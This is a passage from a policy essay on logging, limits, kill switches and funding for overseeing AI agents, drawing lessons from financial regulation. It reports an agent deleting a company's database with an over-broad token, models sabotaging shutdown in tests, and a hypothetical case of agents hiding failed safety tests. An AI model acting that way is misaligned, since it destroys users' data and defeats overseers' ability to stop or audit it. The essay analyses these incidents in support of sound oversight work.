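As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to keep logs of what an AI agent does. Its logging rules, which cover only "high-risk" AI systems, were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

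| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies monitor high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | Logging starts for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | Logging starts for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

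The incident-reporting date comes from Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement*. The reporting duty probably has little effect so far, because the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. Other high-risk systems on the market before their deadline are exempt from the logging rules unless their design changes significantly.

When the rules apply, high-risk systems will have to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces the text, which gives the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The text lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, where logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

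The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record for other systems. Technical standards could fill that gap, but only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the Parliament keeps up to date.

Companies that put a high-risk system on the market will have to keep its logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Organisations that use the system will have to meet the same minimum (European Commission, *Article 26*). Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and neither article requires two companies to make their records match. A purchasing agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk. Even if it did, the pharmacy and the wholesaler could both comply and still have logs that nobody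 could join.

The legal minimum of six months is also short. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its cybersecurity incidents, so a company that kept logs for only six would have already deleted the evidence. The EU's AI Office can fine the companies it directly supervises for up to five years after a violation. It can order them to retain data and fine them if they don't, but it has to know it needs the data before they delete it.

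### Who should hold the records?

A central database like the CAT would be the easiest record to search, but a breach would be much more dangerous. Critics already call the CAT, which holds orders and trades, a honeypot. A database of agent activity could include business correspondence, medical details and any passwords the agents had handled.

Storage would be fairly cheap if companies kept only text. Suppose a company runs 300,000 agent sessions a day, of 100,000 tokens each. At four bytes a token, that is 120 gigabytes a day, or 44 terabytes a year. If storage costs $25 per terabyte per month, keeping a year of logs costs about $13,000 a year. Saving the whole history again at every step could multiply the cost by a hundred, and screenshots or large files would add more.

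Reading the logs would cost much more than keeping them. If using an AI model cost $1 per million tokens, having it read one day's sessions once would cost $30,000. Companies could therefore afford to keep far more records than they could afford to check, but they would need to be able to find the right ones when something goes wrong.

Privacy is a more serious objection. As agents do more on people's behalf, an agent's log becomes a record of what its user does all day. Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how many records investigators can see and how detailed those records are. An investigator might receive only totals, or records without names, and would need a compelling reason to see records that identify people. Futures trading offers a precedent. The CFTC collects identifying information about traders above a certain size to add up their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar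 threshold for agents could leave out most private individuals.

These limits should still allow searches that don't start from a suspect. Replacing each name with a code, as the CAT does, seems a reasonable compromise.

Sharif's draft proposes another way to protect privacy: the log holds a hash of each message, and the company keeps the original. An investigator who later obtains the original can use the hash to check whether anyone has altered it. But hashing doesn't protect short, predictable messages. For example, someone who steals the log could hash every possible phone number and look for a match. The hash is also of little use to an investigator if the company has deleted the original.

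Companies also have trade secrets to protect, such as supplier prices and the instructions they have refined for their agents. AI developers may worry that competitors could train models on their agents' reasoning. EU law already partly addresses this problem in a related setting. A company facing a decision by the AI Office can see the Office's file under terms that protect other companies' business secrets, but the Office can still use whatever it needs to prove a violation.

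The main alternative to a central database is for each company to keep its own records in a common format and give investigators the relevant ones. A single theft would then expose only one company's data, and nobody would spend years arguing over who pays for a shared system. But stock market records were kept in a similar way in 2010, and the SEC spent a summer collecting them. A common format would remove much of the conversion work, though it wouldn't help if a company stalled, deleted its logs or never kept any.

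Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, propose splitting oversight of AI in finance among firms, regulators and independent auditors. Firms would run their own checks beside each AI model, while regulators would run AI agents that read anonymised data from many firms and look for collusion or other dangerous patterns. Kurshan and colleagues favour this split partly because an attacker could otherwise disable oversight by taking over a few components. The anonymised data would need a consistent code for each trader, which the MIDAS data lacked.

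For agents in general, a small central index looks like the best compromise. It would hold task numbers, agent identifiers, times and hashes, while the messages stayed with the companies. In the insulin case, an investigator would look up the task number, see that the pharmacy and the wholesaler both had records, and request them. The hashes would show whether either company had changed its records since Monday. Investigators could also use the index to find some patterns without already having a suspect, such as one agent starting thousands of sub-agents. A thief who stole the index wouldn't get any messages but could learn which companies deal with each other, so the index would still need protection.

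Companies could adopt the task numbers before anyone agrees on who runs the index. Many companies probably haven't connected their agents to anyone else's yet, so adding a number to each request now could avoid the kind of expensive retrofitting that the CAT required.

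## What has to act before a monitor can?

Even a perfect record of the insulin orders would only have explained why nine branches ran out. To prevent a harm, a person or a system has to step in while there is still time:

time to detect + time to decide + time to stop < time until the harm can't be undone

The insulin case left four days to intervene, so a reviewer who read the log on Tuesday could have reinstated the orders. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had about nine seconds. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database and backups with a single request to the cloud provider, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. OpenAI's after-session review, which passed serious cases to people within 30 minutes, would have been too slow to prevent the deletion.

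A better monitor can detect problems sooner, but people still need time to understand an alert and work out what to switch off. So when harm can happen quickly, a simpler safeguard usually has to act first.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million on trades it made on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened.

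Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so if anyone switched the feature on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

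In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that replaced Power Peg and reused the setting that had once activated it. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody else checked, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and nobody acted on them. When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that customers had already received, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

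Senior staff noticed a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed the position but not the limit it had broken, sent no automatic alerts and couldn't block orders. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians tried to fix the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

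By the time Knight stopped the orders, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, according to NYU School of Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had evidence of the problem before the market opened and saw the positions soon after. It spent most of the 45 minutes working out the cause and stopping it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account accumulating the positions, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate, the account would have passed $2 million in under a second. An automatic limit of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, and if losses had stayed in proportion, the mistake would have cost about $7 million.

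Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote real prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send bad orders too. Its compliance staff had listed the company's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. An AI company could make the same mistake by testing every monitor it has and never asking which agents could do serious damage before a monitor responds.

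### The limits markets use

Knight broke the SEC's Market Access Rule, which was adopted in November 2010 and had applied to brokers since July 2011. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, that have an implausible price or size, or that look like duplicates. It must also review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the company had "processes" to comply.

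Markets have further controls for when these checks fail. Wang and Saxena describe how price bands work for large US stocks and mention an EU rule that requires algorithmic traders to have a kill switch.

| Control | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | An order breaks a limit on price, size or total exposure | The broker's system rejects the order |
| Price band | A share's price reaches 5% above or below its five-minute average | Nobody can trade outside the band, and if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
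| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | All US exchanges stop for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day at 20% |
| Kill switch | A person or a preset rule decides that a firm's trading has gone wrong | The firm's unexecuted orders are cancelled |
| Trade cancellation | A trade took place at a price far from the recent one | The exchange undoes the trade |

Cancelling trades afterward is a limited remedy. After Knight's accident, the exchanges cancelled trades in only six of the 154 stocks, those whose prices had moved at least 30% from the opening. Most of the people on the other side of Knight's trades had done nothing wrong. Firms would also have less reason to avoid mistakes if exchanges cancelled them freely.

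### Do halts calm a market?

A trading halt gives people time to find out what is happening, but the prospect of one can make them sell sooner, because they don't want to be stuck with falling shares. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. A new rule paused the stock market for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed it for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market reopened after the pause and within minutes had fallen 7%, so the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. US markets hit their 7% threshold on four days in March 2020 but never reached the next one, at 13%. The wider gap between the US thresholds may have helped, but we can't test what would have happened on those days without the halts.

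Halting one thing can also disrupt others that depend on it. On 24 August 2015, price bands triggered nearly 1,300 trading pauses in US markets, mostly in exchange-traded funds. A fund is hard to value when some of the shares it holds aren't trading.

Wang and Saxena compared several controls in their simulated market, which had one stock worth $100 a share. Each AI agent held 300 shares and decided every four minutes whether to trade, following choices the researchers had recorded from real models. The table shows the average largest drop in price with 400 agents that behaved like a DeepSeek model.

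| Controls | After a fake headline | After a large sell order | During a crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| 400 agents, exchange price band | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| 400 agents, limits on each agent's loss and position | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

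The automatic freeze worked best. It blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes whenever the price fell unusually fast within one minute, without waiting for any AI model to respond. The price band didn't pause trading in any of the fake-headline runs because the agents' sales arrived over about four minutes and lowered the five-minute average that the band was based on.

The action a control takes when it triggers matters a lot. The loss limit in the table stops an agent from trading. When Wang and Saxena replaced it with one that sold the agent's shares, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each sale pushed other agents past their own limits. Having agents decide every minute instead of every four minutes didn't help either, and the crash that began elsewhere deepened to 35.9%.

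These agents didn't know a freeze was possible, so the simulation can't show whether real agents would rush to sell before one. The simulation also can't be compared with a real case yet. FMSB (2026), an industry body that sets standards for financial markets, says autonomous interaction between AI systems isn't yet happening in those markets.

### Which limits would work for AI agents?

Knight's router did its damage through millions of small orders, and a cap on the total could have stopped it early. Caps work the same way for AI agents. Suppose a shop's agent can refund customers up to $50 each, and a fault makes it approve every request, at ten a minute. If nobody notices for two hours, the shop loses up to $60,000. A daily cap of $1,000 would limit that day's loss to $1,000, even if nobody read the alert. Companies can also cap how many emails an agent sends, how many files it changes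 or how many sub-agents it starts.

A cap on the number of requests would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent needed only one to delete the company's production database. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*, the agent was trying to fix a mismatch in login details. It used an access token it had found, and the company hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions. The Verge advises some caution, because part of this account comes from the chatbot itself. If the account is right, a token restricted to the agent's task would have blocked the request.

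A cloud provider could also keep deleted databases for two days, which would give customers that long to notice a deletion instead of nine seconds. Keeping backups where the same token can't reach them would help too. PocketOS did get its data back, after a 30-hour outage.

Some irreversible actions are part of an agent's job, so a company can't forbid them all, but it can require a person to approve them. *Artificial Intelligence and Derivatives Markets*, from the Congressional Research Service, gives the example of a trading system that needs a person's approval once it crosses a monetary threshold. Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England argues that having a person check everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic (*Agents of change*, 2026). If an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, five of them irreversible, and each approval takes two minutes, approving the five takes ten minutes and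 approving all 2,000 takes about 67 hours. People would also stop reading carefully long before they finished, as the testers of Claude Code's permission prompts did.

Agents can have automatic pauses as well. Claude Code's auto mode stops an agent after three refusals in a row, without anyone needing to know what it was trying to do. A company could also pause an agent that starts deleting files ten times as fast as usual.

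These limits should be enforced by ordinary software that the agent can't change or argue with. Payment systems already work this way. Someone might use a persuasive email to get an agent to make a bad payment, but the bank's transaction limit still applies. Builders of trading agents often leave such limits out. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, and none described a way to stop trading without waiting for the AI model. Seven had published code, and none of the seven enforced a limit on losses or positions outside the model. One design's paper described a risk-control agent and an automatic stop on losses, but its code contained neither.

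These were research prototypes, and whoever connects one to a real account might add the missing limits. But professional firms aren't necessarily much better prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

### Doubts about kill switches and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an automatic kill switch needs a trigger that somebody anticipated, which is difficult when agents work in unfamiliar situations. A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, needs a safe state to return to. This works for a database with a backup, but not for an email that has already been sent. A rollback can also make things worse if people misunderstand the fault, as Knight's technicians did.

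Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* points out that stopping the main agent doesn't stop the sub-agents it has already started, or cancel the access keys it has given them. To stop them all with one switch, a company needs to know which sub-agents belong to which task, and the task numbers from the previous section would help with that. The company could also give every sub-agent a key that expires after a few minutes unless the main agent is still running.

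The same post cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 out of 100 runs. It argues that an agent can do this without intending harm, simply because a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task. This is a good reason to put the kill switch somewhere the agent can't access, such as the cloud provider's account settings, but a weaker reason to give up on kill switches, since an agent can't do much once it has lost its computing power and its keys.

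Stopping an agent can also do harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members, who are experts from industry and academia, worried at the February meeting that a kill switch might disrupt critical functions. If a hospital's scheduling agent stops halfway through rearranging a day's operations, some patients may have lost their old slot without getting a new one. The hospital needs to have and practise a fallback, such as finishing the current change and then handing over to staff.

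Under the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems will have to design them so that people can oversee them, and either build in oversight measures or specify them for customers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, though, the Act doesn't clearly oblige customers to put those measures in place. Customers do have to monitor the system and suspend it if it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but that may be too late to prevent a harm that happens quickly.

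### Where the comparison with markets fails

A market price gives everyone the same signal that something is wrong. It updates all day, and people can see it move without needing an explanation. Most agents' work has no equivalent signal. Companies can count deletions, payments or failed logins, but these measure activity more than harm. Deleting a single customer's medical record is more harmful than deleting 10,000 temporary files, which may be part of an agent's job.

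An exchange can also halt all trading on it, and US exchanges can all halt together. Nobody has that power over all agents. An AI company can cut off customers who use its models through its own service, and a cloud provider can freeze an account, but each controls only part of what is running. Neither can stop someone who runs an openly available model on their own computers. The wholesaler and the pharmacy in the insulin case might have depended on four different companies, with no single way to shut everything off.

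Trades are unusually easy to reverse because they only move money and shares on a central record. Even so, Knight had to keep most of its trades. A published password, a leaked medical file or an attack on somebody else's server is much harder to undo, so agents need more protection before they act than trading programs do.

In *Useful Is Not Governable*, the blogger meelod concludes that the useful lesson from finance is to have controls in place before a failure, and that AI doesn't need a literal circuit breaker. This seems right for most agents. Pre-trade checks carry over well because they apply to one order from one firm. They don't need the shared price and central exchange that make market-wide halts hard to carry over.

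### What does a delay cost?

AI agents are in one respect easier to control than trading programs. A one-millisecond check would make a high-frequency trader lose almost every race, since the winner is often only 5 to 10 microseconds ahead. An AI agent may take several seconds per step, so it can go through dozens of simple checks without a noticeable delay.

Checks by another AI model are slower. A monitor that takes three seconds to read each action before it happens adds ten minutes to a 200-step task. If simple rules send it only the riskiest 5% of steps, it adds 30 seconds. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. That is a much stronger objection to approving every step than to a spending cap, which doesn't interrupt the agent until it reaches the limit.

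Handling false alarms can cost more than running the checks. Suppose a company had 30,000 agents working at once, as Anthropic did, and a rule wrongly paused each one every 100 hours. That would cause 300 false pauses an hour. If each took a person two minutes to deal with, ten people would be busy around the clock.

The freeze in Wang and Saxena's simulation had this problem. In a calm hour, it stopped trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek-based agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini-based agents. A less sensitive trigger cut these averages to 0.2 and 1.5 and, combined with the limits on each agent, still prevented nearly all of the extra fall in price. A company can make the same trade-off, and it can use a more sensitive trigger where an agent can resume by itself after a short wait.

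### When every agent keeps to its limits

Limits on individual agents can miss harm that comes from many of them acting together. In the simulated crash that began elsewhere, no attacker was involved and no agent sold more than the 300 shares it held, but 400 agents nearly doubled the fall because they reacted to it in the same way.

Making agents less alike, a common suggestion for reducing the risk of a crash, helped only up to a point in Wang and Saxena's simulation. *Selling Spirals* (Frazier, 2024) reports the economist Tyler Cowen's view that competition will reduce this risk by producing more varied AI models. But when 200 agents in the simulation used a mixture of three models, a fake headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs. Giving agents five investing styles cut this to 4% with 200 DeepSeek-based agents, but with 400 the market crashed every time.

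Frazier also describes a proposal by Albert Kyle, who worked on the official investigation of the 1987 crash. Traders would state how fast they want to buy, and exchanges would spread each order over the day. In the simulation, splitting each sale into four smaller ones over four minutes prevented the crash with 200 agents but not with 400. Kyle had much slower trading in mind, so this isn't a fair test of the proposal.

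Harm that builds slowly can also stay within every limit. According to the CFA Institute, a researcher at the investment firm Two Sigma altered its live trading models for nearly four years without adequate oversight, and the firm settled SEC charges for $90 million in January 2025. A cap on order size probably wouldn't have revealed the changes, so companies still need monitors and records for problems that develop over months.

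Gong (2026) argues in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* that the risk to the whole system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms connect and govern them. At their June meeting, members of the Bank of England consortium suggested that supervisors should ask both whether each firm can use agents safely and whether the wider system can observe, test and contain their behaviour.

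Outside finance, whoever receives the agents' requests may have to set the limit. Suppose 5,000 patients each have an assistant that checks a clinic's website for cancelled appointments once a minute. Each assistant is behaving reasonably, but together they send 5,000 requests a minute and the booking system crashes. No patient's AI company can see the total, but the clinic can see it and could cap it. The clinic could also notify patients when a slot opens so that their assistants don't need to keep checking.

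## Can public overseers afford to keep up?

A spending cap works without anyone watching it, but someone has to check that companies have one and investigate when it fails. In financial markets, public agencies do much of this work with far less money than the firms they oversee. Public bodies that oversee AI have even less. But an overseer may run short of skilled people or access to unreleased models before it runs short of money.

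### Market regulators and trading firms

The table compares two US market regulators with two of the largest trading firms. CIO's *Proposed Federal Budget for Fiscal 2027 Would Cut Staff, Funds for SEC* and Roll Call's *CFTC bucks trend, seeks more money from Congress and proposes fees* (2026) report the agencies' budget requests for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The firms' 2025 revenues come from Sen of Reuters.

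| Organisation | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | $1.9 billion | All its work, including company accounts and investment advisers as well as trading |
| CFTC | $410 million | Oversight of futures, options, swaps and prediction markets |
| Jane Street | $39.6 billion | A year's trading revenue, including gains on stakes in private companies |
| Citadel Securities | $12.2 billion | A year's trading revenue |

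Jane Street alone took in about 17 times what the two agencies requested together. All non-bank trading firms combined took in $114 billion (Hedgeweek, *Non-bank trading firms surge*, 2026), nearly 50 times what the agencies requested.

The gap has widened in 2026. Citadel Securities passed $15 billion in net trading revenue in the first nine months (星島日報, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元*, 2026). Jane Street made more than $40 billion in seven months despite losing $15 billion in July (IBTimes UK, *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*, 2026), an amount that would have funded the CFTC for 36 years.

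Revenue is an imperfect comparison because it doesn't show how much a firm spends on the technology that regulators have to understand. Some of Jane Street's revenue also comes from outside public markets. Private investments added about $830 million in the third quarter of 2025, roughly 12% of the quarter's total, and most of that was a gain on its stake in Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025).

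The SEC's total is also uncertain. Bloomberg's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026) gives $2.08 billion for the same year, of which about $634 million would go to enforcement. Using that total would barely change the ratios.

### AI institutes and AI companies

The figures for AI institutes are older and less complete. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute advertised a budget of about £66 million (nearly $90 million) a year, and it could use government supercomputers. Congress allotted up to $10 million in 2024 to the US institute now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models and helps develop standards. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but some worked on promoting AI.

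*Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for July to September 2026 was $17 billion. The company also made an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic三季度营收同比增长1127% Claude营收170亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Its costs were therefore about $17.6 billion, or $190 million a day. At that rate, Anthropic spends as much as the UK institute's annual budget in about 11 hours and the US institute's 2024 allotment in 75 minutes.

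Those costs cover everything from computing power to sales staff. Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, but that isn't annual spending, so it isn't comparable to a one-year budget.

### What do these ratios prove?

Public overseers can't match the companies' work, but they don't need to, because checking work can cost much less than doing it. For example, Sarao's spoofing would have stood out in a ranking of traders by how many contracts they modified, and a regulator could have produced that ranking without a trading program of its own.

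The same is partly true of AI. The company in an earlier example has 300,000 agent sessions a day. Having a model read each session once would cost about $11 million a year at $1 per million tokens, which is an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Using a model ten times as expensive would cost more than the whole budget. The institute could afford to read a sample, or to read everything with a cheap model, but not to read everything from several companies with the best model.

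Overseers can also make companies supply data at their own expense. Brokers and exchanges pay for the Consolidated Audit Trail database, so its $156 million budget isn't part of the SEC's. If the SEC takes over the database, as it proposed in November, the agency would need about 8% more money just to keep the data it already uses.

For AI, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. They suggest four measures that companies could report:

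- how they use AI in high-stakes decisions
- incidents in which an AI system subverted oversight
- how they divide up their computing power
- how much of their research spending goes on capital, such as computing, instead of staff

A small agency could afford to collect all of this, though it would still need people who could tell when a company had left something out.

Workload per employee is probably a better warning sign than the ratio of budgets. The number of contracts listed on the markets the CFTC oversees has risen 167% since 2024, according to *The facts speak* (2026) by FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The agency's staff fell by 20% over roughly the same period, a member of Congress said in a hearing covered by FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. The agency therefore has more than three times as many contracts per employee.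 Many of the new contracts are in prediction markets and may need little attention, but FIA points out that staff still have to check each product against the law and watch for manipulation.

The SEC lost about 18% of its staff in the year to September 2025, and its division that oversees exchanges and brokers lost 22%, according to *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO. The SEC was left with about 4,000 people to oversee more than 30,000 firms, funds and exchanges. Of 61 employees GAO interviewed, 33 said that people with unique knowledge or specialist expertise had left. The 61 weren't a representative sample, but such losses are worrying because a lack of expertise helped Sarao's spoofing go unnoticed in 2010.

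### People and computing power

Jane Street paid its employees an average of $2.68 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). The SEC's budget request is about $457,000 per employee, which has to cover offices, computers and benefits as well as salaries. Hiring 50 people at Jane Street's average would cost $134 million, a third of the CFTC's budget request, and federal pay rules wouldn't allow it.

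Agencies don't have to match these salaries, because some people will take less money to do public work. But they may not stay long, and an examiner who hopes to work for a trading firm or an AI company later has a reason not to annoy potential employers. A larger budget would help only if the agency could use it to raise pay for the few jobs where it can't compete.

Computing power is a smaller obstacle for testing than for continuous monitoring. Suppose an institute stages 265 cases of misbehaviour to test a company's monitor, about the number needed to detect a ten-point drop in its catch rate. If each case takes 10 million tokens at $10 per million, the computing would cost $26,500, much less than paying experts to design realistic cases. So even an institute with a small budget could run good tests if the company gave it access to the model and the monitor.

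### What the UK regulators' letter says about access

On 16 November 2026, four UK regulators wrote to ministers about personal AI agents, which shop, book or handle accounts for people. The four were the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and Ofcom, which regulates communications. The letter also sets out what they expect of firms bringing these agents to market, according to the forum through which they cooperate (DRCF, 2026).

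The letter's main complaint, quoted in *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), is that contact with firms overall "has not been consistently early or open", although some had come forward in good time and been helpful. The regulators want firms to talk to them before launching agents in the UK.

These are established regulators with legal powers. Only two weeks earlier, they had explained in DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) how existing law applies to such agents. They still couldn't count on hearing about a product in time. A bigger budget would not have fixed that, because a regulator can't examine a product it doesn't know about.

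The complaint concerns only consumer products and voluntary conversations. The quoted passage doesn't name the firms that were slow or accuse any firm of refusing a legal demand for information. But it suggests that even regulators who can fine companies can't rely on the companies' goodwill for information. AI institutes without such powers are probably in a weaker position.

In a September letter to the US Senate, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups argued that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary, and that audits of AI models should be mandatory and independent. A legal right to information would cost an overseer much less than gathering it another way. That right would also need to cover models that companies use internally, since several of the 2026 incidents happened before any public release.

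### Who should pay for oversight?

Congress votes on the budgets of the SEC and CFTC each year. This makes the agencies answerable to elected politicians and keeps the companies they oversee from controlling their funding, but it has not made that funding stable. The federal budget for fiscal 2026 passed only after the longest government shutdown in history, CIO reports, and the SEC requested 11% less for 2027 than its 2026 budget. The agency also plans to hire in areas that support the administration's agenda, so the elected government influences its priorities as well as its size.

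The SEC collects fees on stock trades, and these have historically brought in more than Congress lets it spend. Fees therefore don't protect an agency's budget unless the agency can keep them. The FCA's budget is better protected because it charges the firms it regulates and doesn't need Parliament to vote on its funding each year, though the government still appoints its leaders.

The White House wants the CFTC to cover its whole $410 million budget with transaction fees. Several administrations have proposed this, and Congress has rejected it each time. The chairman of the Senate Agriculture Committee opposes the fees because farmers use futures to protect themselves from falling prices, and Roll Call quotes the head of FIA calling the plan "a tax on hedging". If traders exchanged 5 billion contracts a year, the fee would average about 8 cents per contract. That seems small for farmers,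 but it would matter to a firm that trades millions of contracts for tiny profits. FIA supports the bigger budget but wants taxpayers to fund it.

A levy of 0.13% on Anthropic's revenue alone would pay for the whole UK institute, if that revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year. But only a handful of companies would pay an AI levy. A stock market regulator with thousands of fee-payers can upset any one of them without risking much of its budget, but an AI regulator that got a third of its money from one company would lose funding if that company shrank or moved abroad. Fixing the budget for several years and adjusting the levy to cover it would reduce that problem.

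Industry-run bodies such as FINRA get most of their money from the firms they police, so they don't have to wait for Congress to fund them. FINRA has been fairly stable and competent. It took over the Consolidated Audit Trail after another contractor missed its deadline, and it has penalised its own members for bad reporting. Its independence is more doubtful, since the industry has seats on its board, and it works under the SEC, which can overrule it. The long dispute over paying for the audit trail shows how hard it is to divide a bill when some of the companies involved control the budget. An AI version would have far fewer members, so the largest companies could dominate it more easily.

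Companies can also pay outside assessors directly, but this creates a conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage investments paid credit rating agencies to rate those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to some that later collapsed. Auditors have a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them. The US responded to accounting scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

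That board had a budget of $400 million in 2025, almost as much as the CFTC's, so paying for assessors privately didn't remove the need for public money or a levy. The board's funding was also less secure than it looked. When Congress considered folding it into the SEC, the SEC's chair conceded that the agency had savings to cover only $100 million of the cost (Roland (2025), in *US SEC’s Atkins acknowledges $300 million shortfall in absorbing PCAOB*).

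Companies can limit an assessor as much by controlling access as by controlling payment. In METR's broadest exercise, for example, any of the companies could have left quietly. I think company-funded assessment would work best if a public body chose the assessor and collected the fee, so that a company couldn't replace an assessor who found problems.

### Regulators' own AI agents

Regulators hope AI will let a small staff supervise more activity. The FCA is exploring agents as a "first responder" to help monitor wholesale markets, where it handles a billion rows of data a day, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up* (2026). It already regulates 35,500 firms and expects to start supervising about 60,000 more businesses for money laundering.

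Having an agent read all that market data would be too expensive. At 50 tokens per row and $1 per million tokens, reading a billion rows a day would cost $50,000 a day, and ordinary software can look for unusual patterns far more cheaply. Agents seem more useful for the next stage, such as collecting a trader's other orders and any relevant news before a person decides whether to open a case. That could save investigators a lot of time, but they would still need to check a sample of the cases the agents dismissed.

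The CFTC is at an earlier stage. Its chairman, Michael Selig, told Congress in April that the agency was running "more efficiently and effectively than ever before" and credited new tools, including AI. But FedScoop found only three uses in the agency's AI inventory, and when a member of Congress asked for details, Selig pointed to Microsoft 365 products that would let staff start using AI. This is weak evidence that technology has made up for losing a fifth of the staff. The agency has requested another $11 million for its data division, which suggests that much of the work remains to be done.

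A lawyer at Holland & Knight, a firm that represents financial companies, sees a similar risk at the SEC. The lawyer, quoted in the firm's *In the Headlines* (2026), expects tighter budgets to mean longer examinations because the SEC already has more firms to examine than its staff can handle, though the agency plans to rely more on technology.

AI may also widen the gap between rich and poor regulators. In the International Monetary Fund technical note *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025) found that adoption by financial authorities varies a lot between countries, largely because their resources differ. To save money safely with an AI model, an agency first needs clean data and people who can test the model.

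### Renting a monitor from the company it monitors

Most regulators will rent AI models because they can't afford to train their own. This is a fairly ordinary supplier relationship when a market regulator uses Microsoft's tools to look for spoofing, but the conflict of interest is more serious when an AI institute uses Claude to investigate Anthropic.

Suppose the institute suspects that a company's agents have been hiding failed safety tests, and it asks the company's own model to search the records. If the company can read the institute's requests, it learns what the institute suspects. The company could also change the model during the investigation, which might unintentionally change the results. Even if the company doesn't interfere, the model may have the same blind spots as the agents. Goel and colleagues found that models tend to favour answers from models similar to themselves.

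The institute could reduce these risks by using models from several companies and insisting on contracts that stop suppliers from reading its requests or withdrawing a model without notice. It could also run an openly available model on its own computers, which would give it full control over the monitor, though that monitor might be less capable. A sensible split would be to run sensitive searches on its own model and use rented models for work that reveals little, such as summarising published documents.

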